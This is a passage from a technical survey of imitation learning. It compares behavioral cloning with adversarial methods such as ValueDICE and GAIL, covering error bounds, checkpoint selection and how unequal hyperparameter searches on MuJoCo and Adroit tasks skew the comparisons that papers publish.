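The proof does not fully cover the algorithm used in practice. It assumes a discount factor of zero, while ValueDICE's default is 0.99, and Li and colleagues say that extending the result to values above zero is technically difficult. A neural network also cannot adjust ν independently for each state-action pair, and two methods that share an optimum on the recorded states may still generalize differently to other states or reach the optimum at different speeds. Their second theorem fills part of the gap. It covers a related method that minimizes the absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's visits at every step. The cloning solution is again optimal if there is one trajectory, the number of states is finite, and the policy is forced to act at random in unrecorded states.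 Li and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for other adversarial methods trained offline.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. ValueDICE with a discount factor of zero still beat unregularized behavioral cloning, so its advantage did not depend on accounting for future steps. Access to the environment also made little difference to ValueDICE when the trajectory was complete.

The equivalence depends on having no other data. In a small example with states arranged in a ring, Kostrikov and colleagues recorded the expert in only three states, and ValueDICE learned to return to them from the others. Cloning has no basis for choosing actions in those other states. ValueDICE can choose them only with information about where actions lead from the unrecorded states, which an offline recording of the expert does not contain.

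### Why one complete recording can be enough

According to the classical argument, a policy trained on one trajectory should suffer badly from compounding errors. It may not, and the reason is easiest to see in a problem with a finite number of states, |S|, and episodes of T steps (many of these papers write H for T). The cloned policy is then a lookup table that copies the expert in every state in the training data and guesses elsewhere.

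If the expert occupies a state at step t with probability p, all m recorded trajectories miss that state at step t with probability (1 − p)^m. The state therefore adds p(1 − p)^m to the chance of meeting an unseen state at that step. This product is at most 1/m, because a state the expert visits often is unlikely to be missing from the data. Summing over all states bounds the expected error rate by |S|/m. Substituting this rate for ε in the classical bound T²ε gives a loss of order |S|T²/m, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved for deterministic experts.

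Now suppose that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If an episode begins in a recorded starting state, the table supplies the expert's first action, which leads to the second recorded state, and the policy follows the recording in this way to the end. It therefore makes no mistakes that could compound. The policy can lose reward only if the starting state is unseen, which happens with probability of at most order |S|/m and reduces the return by at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most of order |S|T/m. Li and colleagues use this bound to explain their result.

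With 10 states, 100-step episodes and 2,000 trajectories, the general bound on the loss is 50 out of 100 and the deterministic bound is 0.5, ignoring constants. In the deterministic case, if every episode starts in the same state, one complete trajectory is enough to bring the loss to zero.

MuJoCo's robots come close to this ideal. Their transitions are almost deterministic, and each episode starts from a narrow range of postures. But postures are continuous, so a robot almost never starts in exactly a recorded one, and a network reproduces joint forces only approximately. The table argument therefore makes the good results unsurprising but does not guarantee them. The network still has to generalize across the small gaps between recorded and actual states, which may be why weight decay mattered so much.

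### What removing steps does

If a researcher subsamples an expert trajectory by keeping one step in 20, the policy may copy the expert correctly in a recorded state and then arrive in a state that the researcher deleted. The lookup table has to guess there, even though the dynamics are deterministic and the expert visited that state. A neural network can interpolate between the recorded states on either side, but it must do so 19 times for every recorded step, and an error at any of them can take it off the trajectory.

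Adversarial methods are less affected because they learn from where their own actions lead. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this for an idealized method on problems where a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, as when a robot falls and its episode ends. The method compares the learner's visits to states with the expert's at every step. It has no example of the right action in a state missing from the expert's demonstrations. But a wrong action there would keep the learner from reaching demonstrated states later, so the comparison at later steps still favors the right action.

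For these problems, they proved that the loss is at most of order min(1, √(|S|/m)), regardless of episode length. This bound does not hold in problems where no state leads to any other. Later steps then carry no information about earlier choices, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the episode length T.

The direct evidence on subsampling is weaker than the argument. In Li and colleagues' experiment with ten subsampled trajectories, ValueDICE failed even with access to the environment, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked. They attributed the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value function that steadies training. They suggested that ValueDICE had avoided this problem on complete trajectories because it was behaving like cloning. However, keeping one step in 20 from ten 1,000-step trajectories leaves 500 pairs, half as many as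 in the single complete trajectory. More importantly, Li and colleagues report no run of their regularized cloning on the subsampled data, so better training might have recovered part of the performance lost by deleting steps.

The three explanations have different kinds of support. A controlled comparison on one trajectory supports the poor-training explanation. The subsampling explanation has a clear mechanism and a related experiment with ValueDICE. The easy-task explanation rests on the structure of the simulator and on the success of cloning from one demonstration, since neither group tested whether cloning fails with noisier transitions or more varied starting states. The explanations also reinforce one another. On an easy task, a complete recording is enough if cloning is trained well, but subsampling makes the recording incomplete.

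### Lower bounds and their assumptions

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no offline algorithm can avoid the factor of T² in the worst case. For every learner there is a problem with a deterministic expert on which the expected loss is at least of order min(T, |S|T²/m). The bound holds even if the learner runs its own policy for m episodes and queries the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, as DAgger does. In states it has never visited, the learner has no data on the expert's action or on where any action leads, and the proof uses problems in which a wrong guess there reduces the reward for the rest of the episode.

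The result assumes finitely many states and lets the expert follow a separate rule at each time step, so an example from step 5 doesn't help at step 6. It also describes the hardest problems, which may not resemble a given benchmark. For example, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning has zero loss after a single trajectory on the problem Ross and Bagnell used in 2010 to illustrate quadratic error. Ross and Bagnell's example has quadratic error because it assumes a learner that errs at a fixed rate.

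The bound changes when the transition probabilities are known. If the expert is also deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm achieves a loss of order |S|T^(3/2)/m or better. It copies the expert in recorded states, and in the others it chooses actions that bring its visits close to the expert's. The lower bound in this setting grows only in proportion to T. A simulator can therefore help even a method that already copies every recorded action.

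The lower bound does not show that cloning is optimal for the MuJoCo tasks when no interaction is allowed. Li and colleagues suggest that it does, because a fallen robot resembles the states with no return in the hard problems. But a method that is unbeatable in the worst case can still be beaten on a particular task, and they themselves attribute cloning's success to these tasks avoiding the worst case.

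Foster and colleagues get rid of the quadratic factor by changing the assumptions about the policies. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner considers and R the largest total reward an episode can yield. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, cloning with the log loss loses at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps does not appear. With up to one unit of reward per step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.

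Their proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps, using the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. Both visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. Errors on the expert's states therefore carry over to the learner's states without an extra factor of T, and an episode with any disagreement loses at most R in reward.

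This is consistent with the lower bound because the size of Π depends on whether the steps share a policy. If one lookup table serves every step, log|Π| is |S| times the logarithm of the number of actions. If each step has its own table, log|Π| is T times larger and the quadratic growth returns. Most practical policies use one network for every step, so the favorable case usually applies. Foster and colleagues also proved that, in this case, no algorithm can improve on order T/m for every set of policies, even if it can query an expert during training.

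Much depends on the assumption that Π contains the expert. When the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, standard cloning can lose an additional RTε, which is again quadratic in T if every step carries reward. When the expert is stochastic, the number of trajectories needed can grow with T² even if Π contains the expert. The Walker experiments satisfied the assumption by design, because the learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's and the recorded expert always took the mean of its Gaussian action distribution. The episodes ran for only 50 to 500 steps, compared with 1,000 in the usual benchmark. In a task where a language model had to close open brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex policy, and cloning's loss did increase with length.

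### Continuous actions

This theory is also hard to apply to joint forces, because they are continuous. A force drawn from a bell curve has zero chance of exactly matching the expert's, so a cloned walker disagrees with its expert at the first step of every episode, and the probability in Foster and colleagues' proof is always 1. Simchowitz and colleagues object more generally that the distances used in such proofs cannot be made small for deterministic policies with continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise calls the discrete results ill-suited to continuous control. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental result on Walker.

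Simchowitz and colleagues used two candidate systems, each with its own expert, to prove that imitation errors can grow exponentially. Both systems settle down if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable, but either expert's policy would destabilize the other system. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell the two systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilizes at least one of the systems, and small errors then multiply at every step.

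In a simulation of a system of this kind, a policy cloned with squared error drifted far from the expert. Diffusion Policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, drifted less, and committing to blocks of four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) reduced the drift further. Even so, applying random forces or no forces at all eventually did better than every learned policy. If the system can be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case, whatever form its policy takes.

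These findings suggest that training a baseline well involves more than tuning its hyperparameters. A researcher who tunes the learning rate and weight decay of a standard network may still be using the wrong kind of policy, and adding demonstrations that cover more states may help more than tuning either setting. The 2025 paper on action chunking studies these two changes, to the policy's output and to how the data is collected. The negative results do not conflict with the walkers' near-expert performance, because they concern specially constructed systems and allow cloning to succeed when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Neither Spencer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured that spread in their data.

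### Variation between checkpoints

Li and colleagues' training curves show that the score of a cloned policy can depend on when training stops. The usual safeguard is to keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, but this works only if that error predicts the return.

Foster and colleagues examined this within a single training run on Walker, with 500 trajectories of 500 steps, by plotting the validation loss of successive checkpoints against their reward. The two were closely related with the log loss. The relation was weaker with squared error, and a cluster of checkpoints had roughly equal validation losses but different rewards, so choosing among them by validation loss would be partly a matter of luck. By the end of training, the policies trained with each loss performed similarly on this task.

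This is one run on one robot, with about 250 times as much data as a single benchmark trajectory. Still, it raises a practical problem for the deterministic policy that Li and colleagues recommend, which trains on squared error. That loss did better with one trajectory, but its validation error may be less informative.

Holding out data causes another problem when there are few demonstrations. Foster and colleagues could reserve whole trajectories for validation. With only one trajectory, a researcher has to reserve some of its steps, and removing steps at random leaves gaps much like those from subsampling. Weight decay allows training on the whole trajectory, but the researcher still has to choose its strength. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest environment return avoids both difficulties, but it gives cloning access to the true reward, so a fair comparison would have to give every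 method the same access.

### Tasks where good training may not suffice

Spencer and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too easy to show compounding error, so they do not conclude from their high scores that it is a minor problem. They give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a network that receives the previous action as input can achieve low error on held-out recordings by repeating it. But when the network drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input for the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

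They tested a mild version by adding the previous action to the input to behavioral cloning. The average return fell from 5349 to 4451 on Walker and from 3353 to 2919 on Ant, and changed little on the other tasks. The spreads were wide (± 1491 on Walker with the extra input), so these drops at best suggest that the extra input hurt performance.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, where they place the standard benchmarks, the candidate policies include the expert's, and enough data and optimization can drive the error to zero. In the hard regime, no candidate matches the expert, and the learner reaches some states that the expert never visits. The mismatch can arise because the network is too limited or because the learner's sensors miss something the expert could see. In this regime, the quadratic loss is unavoidable in the worst case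 unless the learner can query the expert, and even that can't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

Between these lies a regime in which no candidate matches the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, cloning's extra cost is at most

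min(TCuε, T²ε).

For T = 1,000, C = 5, u = 1 and an error rate ε of 0.001, the bound is 5, whereas the quadratic term alone would give 1,000. Spencer and colleagues' algorithm, ALICE, uses a simulator to estimate which states the learner visits too often and gives the expert's actions in those states more weight. One version removes the factor C, which would reduce the bound to 1 if the estimated weights were exact. They could not show this advantage on the benchmarks, because ALICE starts from a cloned policy and cloning had left almost nothing to improve.

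Good cloning scores on these robots are therefore weak evidence of how well cloning would work on a car with limited sensors or a robot on uneven ground. The evidence for rival methods in such settings is equally weak, because their published advantages come largely from the same simulated tasks. Li and colleagues ask for benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states. Spencer and colleagues want a shared set of demonstrations and tasks whose difficulty researchers can adjust. They also propose replacing the usual scale, which runs from random actions to the expert, with one that runs from carefully optimized cloning to carefully optimized DAgger.

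## How much can an unreported hyperparameter search change a result?

None of the early comparisons reports a hyperparameter search for behavioral cloning, though several report a small one for a competing method. Because researchers usually publish the best score they find, searching only 25 configurations for one of two equally good methods can make it score much higher than the other.

### The best of n

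Suppose a researcher draws configurations at random and trains one policy with each. Let F(y) be the probability that a single configuration scores y or less. The best of n configurations scores y or less only if all n of them do, so if the scores are independent,

P(best ≤ y) = F(y)ⁿ.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(y) = y and the expected best score from n trials is n/(n + 1). That is 0.50 for one trial and 0.96 for 25, so two identical methods would appear to differ by 0.46 if one got a single trial and the other got 25. With Ho and Ermon's largest datasets, GAIL led behavioral cloning by more than 0.46 only on Walker and Humanoid.

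The method with more trials has the advantage whatever the shape of F. If ties are impossible, each of the 26 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the method with a single trial wins only one time in 26. The size of the advantage depends on how much scores vary between configurations. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. That adds 0.1 to a method's score if the standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.4 if it is 0.2. Returns diminish quickly. In the evenly spread case, going from 25 trials to 100 adds less than 0.03, so an unequal search distorts the comparison most when one method had almost no search.

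Scores often vary widely between hyperparameter configurations. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten methods that learn from fixed datasets. They included behavioral cloning and several forms of offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards, but no inverse reinforcement learning. Scores varied more between configurations than between random seeds in 92% of the 731 method-dataset combinations, or 83% with outlying configurations removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

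Omi and colleagues also compared a software library's default settings with tuned ones, for six methods on 25 environments. The interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 for the best quarter of tuned configurations. Earlier comparisons had often ranked behavioral cloning near the bottom. After they tuned every method, it ranked around the middle in continuous control and second on Atari games, behind a version of cloning that filters the data first.

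### The winner's own score

The best run in a hyperparameter search may have scored highest because of a lucky seed. Suppose 25 configurations all have a true average score of 0.70, and the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each configuration is run once, the best score will be about 0.90 on average, but rerunning the winning configuration with new seeds will give an average of 0.70. Reporting the winning run's score therefore overstates the method's performance by about 0.20 on average.

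The remedy is to choose a configuration, run it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this two-stage procedure, with several runs per configuration during the search. Omi and colleagues likewise trained each chosen configuration with five seeds. They chose the configuration at the 95th percentile, which is less likely than the top scorer to rank highly because of a lucky run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also warns that the configuration with the best measured score is often not the best one. To reduce the noise, its method resamples the results many times, selects the top-scoring configuration each time and averages the selected settings.

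Rerunning the selected configurations with new seeds does not correct for an unequal search. A researcher probably has a better configuration after 25 trials than after one, and the new runs will still show that advantage. A fair comparison needs a similar search for each method and new runs of the selected configurations.

Choosing among checkpoints adds more candidates to the search. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), the search evaluated each configuration ten times during training, averaged ten episodes each time and kept the highest average. A configuration with erratic returns can win such a search because of one good evaluation.

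### Selecting without the true reward

Imitation learning researchers commonly choose hyperparameters by environment return, which the learner is not supposed to need. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained 13,500 agents to measure how much this matters in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*.

Hussenot and colleagues compared cloning, an adversarial method close to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). PWIL uses reinforcement learning to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's state-action pairs, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Five of the nine tasks used the MuJoCo robots Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The other four, from the Adroit collection, were opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving an object. Each method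 trained on 11 trajectories per MuJoCo task or 20 per Adroit task, with five more held out. They considered subsampling the trajectories hard to justify for practical use and did not do it.

For each method and task, they drew 100 random configurations and trained each with five seeds. Cloning ran for 60,000 updates, while the other methods ran for a million environment steps. They then simulated practitioners with a smaller budget. Each practitioner drew 25 of the 100 configurations, picked a winner by one criterion and received whatever environment return that winner earned. They repeated this 20 times per seed, or 100 times in all, for each of these criteria:

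- **Environment return**, the usual choice.
- **Action error**, the mean squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions in demonstrated states.
- **State distance**, the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits and those the expert visits.
- **Learned reward**, the total that the policy earns under the imitation method's own reward. Cloning has none.
- **Novelty**, the error of a network trained to make predictions on expert states. A high error suggests that the policy has reached unfamiliar states.

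When Hussenot and colleagues used environment return to choose both the configuration and the checkpoint, all three methods matched or exceeded the expert on almost every task. Cloning clearly outperformed the expert on the pen task, even though it is trained only to copy the expert. They attribute such results to the selection process.

The other criteria did worse than return, especially on the four Adroit manipulation tasks, where most of them left all three methods well short of their return-selected scores. State distance was the best substitute for return for every method. Using it to choose both the method and the configuration gave results close to the expert's level on both groups of tasks. Novelty worked well on the MuJoCo robots but not on Adroit. Learned reward was usually worse than action error. This is unsurprising for the adversarial method, because its discriminator keeps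 changing, so high scores in different runs may not mean the same thing. Computing action error and state distance on held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference.

A published score whose hyperparameters were chosen by return therefore tends to overstate what a user without a reward function would get. Choosing by return may also change the ranking, since some methods may lose more than others when return is unavailable. Action error is the only substitute that can be computed from the recordings alone, but it favors cloning, which trains on it. Choosing a method by action error gave about the same results as always choosing cloning, even where another method was better. State distance avoids that bias, but measuring it requires running every candidate policy in the environment, so cloning loses its advantage of needing no interaction.

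### Settings chosen on another task

A practitioner could instead tune on a similar task that has a reward and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks. They chose configurations by return on one task, trained on another and used state distance to select the checkpoint. With settings chosen on Hopper, normalized scores on the door task were 1.01 for cloning, 0.08 for adversarial imitation and 0.03 for PWIL.

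Cloning loses some comparisons. With settings chosen on the task itself, it scored 0.55 on HalfCheetah and 0.65 on Humanoid, while adversarial imitation scored 1.06 and 1.10. The table below averages each method's scores over all nine tasks. The last column uses the settings from the single task whose settings gave the best average across all nine, including that task.

| Method | Settings chosen on the test task | Settings chosen on a different task | Settings from the best single task |
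|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| PWIL | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Behavioral cloning ranks last of the three methods when each method's settings are chosen for the task, but first when they were chosen for a different task. With the best single source of settings, the three methods are practically tied. A method's peak performance therefore doesn't show how sensitive it is to its settings, and Hussenot and colleagues recommend comparing methods on both.

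Cloning's settings transferred well in only one direction. Those chosen on the MuJoCo robots scored between 0.82 and 1.14 on the door, hammer and pen tasks, but those chosen on Adroit tasks scored only 0.15 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah. (Hussenot and colleagues describe the opposite direction in their text, but their figures support this one.)

These numbers also depend on the search ranges and the training lengths. Spencer and colleagues trained cloned policies that matched the expert on HalfCheetah, but they used 20 million updates and 25 trajectories. Cloning's 0.55 may be partly due to the limit of 60,000 updates, which the search held fixed.

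Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single number for sensitivity:

Φ = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score that one fixed configuration achieves across all tasks).

A method with Φ near zero has one configuration that works on nearly every task. Subtracting the table's last column from its first gives a rough estimate of Φ, which is more than twice as large for adversarial imitation as for cloning. The estimate is rough because Hussenot and colleagues chose each configuration on a single task, while Φ requires the configuration with the best average across all tasks.

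Adkins and colleagues applied Φ to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 625 configurations on five simulated robots and 200 runs of each. They tested several ways of rescaling the quantities that PPO learns from, some of which other researchers had promoted as making tuning easier. None both raised the tuned score and lowered Φ. All three ways of rescaling the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised both the tuned score and Φ, and for two of them Φ rose more than the score. Using a newer reinforcement learning algorithm inside an imitation method may therefore raise the published score but also require more tuning by the user.

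Φ depends on the tasks chosen and the fineness of the search, and it does not measure how many hyperparameters need tuning. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count the fewest hyperparameters one must tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

### Score against search budget

When methods differ in how sensitive they are to hyperparameters, which one scores higher can depend on the number of search trials. Suppose every configuration of one method scores 0.8, while another method scores 1 with a tenth of its configurations and 0 with the rest. The second method's expected best score is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n random trials, which is 0.10 after one trial, 0.65 after ten and 0.93 after 25. It overtakes the first method at 16 trials. If a paper reports only the result after 25 trials, a reader who can run only five won't see that the first method has the higher expected score at that budget.

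Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. This requires no extra training, because the scores from one random search are enough to estimate the whole curve:

expected best of n = Σ v · [F̂(v)ⁿ − F̂(v−)ⁿ].

The sum runs over the distinct scores v in the search, where F̂(v) is the fraction of trials that scored v or less and F̂(v−) is the fraction that scored less than v. In their experiment with two text classifiers, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network did better with more.

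Dodge and colleagues' formula gives an estimate that is slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and proposed averaging the best score over every subset of n different trials instead. For five trials that scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.70 for a budget of two, while the average over all pairs is 0.74. The formula is lower because it can count the same trial twice. In simulations of another pair of text classifiers, with 25 trials each, the bias reversed the average ranking at budgets of 20 to 25.

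Small searches also leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search results. One classifier beat the other at some point on the curves estimated from one sample, but never on those estimated from the other. The usual way to express this uncertainty, the bootstrap, fails here because it resamples the observed scores, which rarely include the best possible one. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials and a budget of 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

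Lourie and colleagues instead put a confidence band around F and raise its edges to the nth power. A standard bound shows why 25 trials reveal so little. At 95% confidence, the observed fraction F̂ can differ from F by up to

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 25)) ≈ 0.27.

If 90% of observed trials scored below some level, the true proportion could be anywhere from 63% to 100%, so the probability that the best of ten trials stays below that level could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Lourie and colleagues use a narrower confidence band. At 80% confidence, 48 trials per model were enough to distinguish two language models at every budget.

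Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, applied these curves to imitation learning. They compared 15 methods, including cloning and GAIL, on nine small tasks, most of them grid mazes. For each task they trained 50 random configurations of every method and plotted the expected best reward for budgets of 1 to 45 configurations. Their tables report this reward for a budget of 10.

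The search varied only the learning rate for both cloning and GAIL, so it could not have found, for example, a better weight decay for cloning. GAIL had also been unstable until Weihs and colleagues rescaled its rewards and pretrained its discriminator. They did this before the search, so the curve does not include that work. Such a curve shows how much tuning a method needs within a given search space, but leaves out the work of finding a good space.

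*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reports that behavioral cloning is often the better choice when a user can test only a few policies in the environment. Omi and colleagues found that most of the gain in continuous control came within 25 to 50 trials, which they recommend as a practical budget, but the ranking of methods took more trials to stabilize. A search that finds a good policy can therefore still be too small to show which method is best.

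### What a paper should report

The recommendations of Dodge, Omi and Patterson and their colleagues suggest that a comparison should include:

- the range of values tried for each hyperparameter, for every method including the baseline;
- the number of configurations, and how the researchers chose them;
- the rule for selecting the configuration and the checkpoint, and whether it uses the environment return;
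- the expected best score as a function of the number of trials;
- scores for the selected configuration from new seeds.

Most papers used to report little about their hyperparameter searches. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 natural language processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges.

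An unreported hyperparameter search can hide a weak baseline. Dodge and colleagues re-tuned four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, taken from an earlier paper that had not described its search. The simplest baseline needed two random hyperparameter trials to match its published score in expectation, while the earlier paper's new method needed 20. With a large search budget, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and which one scored best depended on the budget.

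*Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) is an imitation learning paper that reports its hyperparameter search clearly. The researchers tried 1,000 random configurations per environment for every method, including the baselines. They then chose each hyperparameter's value separately, by its average success rate among the better half of the configurations. Readers can see that the search budgets were equal and that the selection used the task's true measure of success.

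Giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair comparison, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. One method may have a larger search space, take longer to train or benefit from years of experience with which values work. Their rule for unequal budgets is that if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning would not change the conclusion, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Ho and Ermon's result on Reacher may be a win for the method with the smaller budget, since cloning stayed ahead after they had tried three settings for GAIL, but readers can't be sure without knowing how they tuned cloning.

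## What did the large ablation study of adversarial imitation find?

Adversarial imitation has many more hyperparameters than behavioral cloning, so a search has more chances to improve it. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which of these hyperparameters matter. They used cloning only as an optional way to initialize the policy and did not compare it with adversarial imitation. Their results therefore show how much tuning can change the performance of adversarial imitation, but not whether it would outperform cloning.

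### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote one program that can reproduce most adversarial imitation methods, including Discriminator-Actor-Critic and, mostly, AIRL. Its settings control the reward formula, the discriminator, the networks and the reinforcement learning algorithm. That algorithm can be PPO, which learns mainly from fresh experience, or SAC, TD3 or D4PG, which reuse stored experience.

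The ten tasks came from eight environments. Five were the MuJoCo robots Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. The other three were pen, door and hammer from Adroit. Door and hammer each counted as two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person.

Each task had 11 trajectories, and the researchers kept every 20th state-action pair from them. Subsampling especially hurts cloning, so readers can't replace the missing cloning scores with those of Hussenot and colleagues, who used complete trajectories.

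In the first sweep, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 120,000 agents, using 12,083 configurations per task with the values of 57 hyperparameters drawn independently at random. They then dropped the options that had clearly done badly, including PPO, the highest and lowest discount factors and the smallest critics (the networks that estimate future reward). In the second sweep, they varied 43 hyperparameters over 25,334 configurations per task and trained more than 250,000 agents. Most of the conclusions come from this sweep. They used a third sweep, of about 80,000 agents, to study ways to train efficiently. They released the program, the raw results and a notebook for analyzing them.

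The study tested each agent ten times during training, for 50 episodes each time, and averaged the ten results. This score rewards fast learning. An agent that earns nothing for the first half of training and then matches the expert scores about 0.5. On Humanoid, the 95th percentile in the second sweep was 0.53 by this measure and 0.87 for the final policies. A choice can therefore rank highly because it saves environment steps, which matters less to someone with a fast simulator.

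### How to read a random sweep

The main analysis uses the conditional 95th percentile. To judge a reward formula, for example, the researchers took every configuration that used it and found the score that 95% of them did not exceed. The chance that 13 random configurations all stay below that score is 0.95¹³, or about 0.5. The percentile is therefore roughly the score a researcher could expect after choosing that formula, trying 13 random settings of everything else, and picking the best by environment return.

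The second analysis measures how often each choice appears in the best 5% of configurations. Suppose a sweep draws three reward formulas equally often, so each appears in a third of all configurations. If one of them appears in half of the best 5%, the ratio of its two shares is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the choice helps.

An ordinary ablation changes one setting and holds the rest fixed, often at values that suited the original setting, so the score may drop only because the other settings no longer fit. In the random sweep, each option appears alongside thousands of combinations of the others, and a high percentile of the scores reflects combinations that suit it. The method favors options that work over a wide range of settings, so one that needs careful tuning will look worse than it would if a specialist tuned it.

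The percentiles of the final scores also show how much a search over configurations can improve the score. By the same arithmetic, the best of 7 random configurations exceeds the 90th percentile about half the time, and the best of 69 exceeds the 99th percentile about as often. The table gives these percentiles on the normalized scale for the tasks with machine-generated demonstrations.

| Task | First sweep: 7 trials | 13 trials | 69 trials | Second sweep: 7 trials | 13 trials | 69 trials |
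|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Walker | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Pen | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Door | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
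| Hammer | 0.16 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.37 |

On Humanoid, a researcher could honestly report a result anywhere from 0.06 to 1.01 for adversarial imitation, depending on the number of trials and the ranges searched. Narrowing the ranges raised the result of a 13-trial search from 0.30 to 0.87. Finding the narrower ranges required training 120,000 agents, which researchers who later start from those ranges would probably not count when reporting the size of their own search.

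The first sweep also shows that one failed configuration is weak evidence against an algorithm, since 90% of the sweep's configurations scored 0.06 or less on Humanoid. In *KlaskTron-IL*, GAIL trained stably on the peg-and-ball game but played poorly. The discriminator had learned that staying close to the ball is typical of the expert, but training with PPO on this signal did not produce good play. The paper tested one configuration and reasonably does not treat the failure as a fundamental limit of GAIL.

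### Details that outweigh the algorithm

Observation normalization rescales each number in the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program could compute the means and standard deviations once from the demonstrations, or keep updating them from the learner's experience. The choice of normalization often changed the score much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did. Normalization helped greatly on some tasks and hurt on others, and which version worked better also varied. Orsini and colleagues list a best value for every other hyperparameter, but for this one they write only that it depends on the environment.

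*NASDAQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning, without imitation. In its ablation with five seeds, simple normalization raised the average return on Humanoid from 4,977 to 9,658. On Hopper the average fell from 1,959 to 1,697, though the confidence intervals overlap. Part of the effect in adversarial imitation may therefore come from the reinforcement learning inside it. If two methods in a table treat their inputs differently, that difference could account for the gap between their results, and many papers mention how they treat inputs only in an appendix, if at all.

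PPO needed far more environment steps than the other three algorithms, which performed about equally well. The discount factor was among the most important hyperparameters, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked on every task. A larger critic helped considerably, but the size of the policy network hardly mattered. Because cloning has no critic, a table comparing it with adversarial imitation might list only the policy's size and omit the critic's, which mattered more.

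AIRL's discriminator did not help. Subtracting the log-probability of the learner's action, as AIRL does, clearly lowered scores, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. The shaping term made little difference. Fu and colleagues designed both parts to recover a reward that transfers to new dynamics, but this study did not test transfer.

### Rewards with only one sign

The sweeps included these ways of turning the discriminator's output into a reward, where D is the probability that a pair came from the expert:

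- −log(1 − D), GAIL's reward, which is always positive;
- log D, which is always negative;
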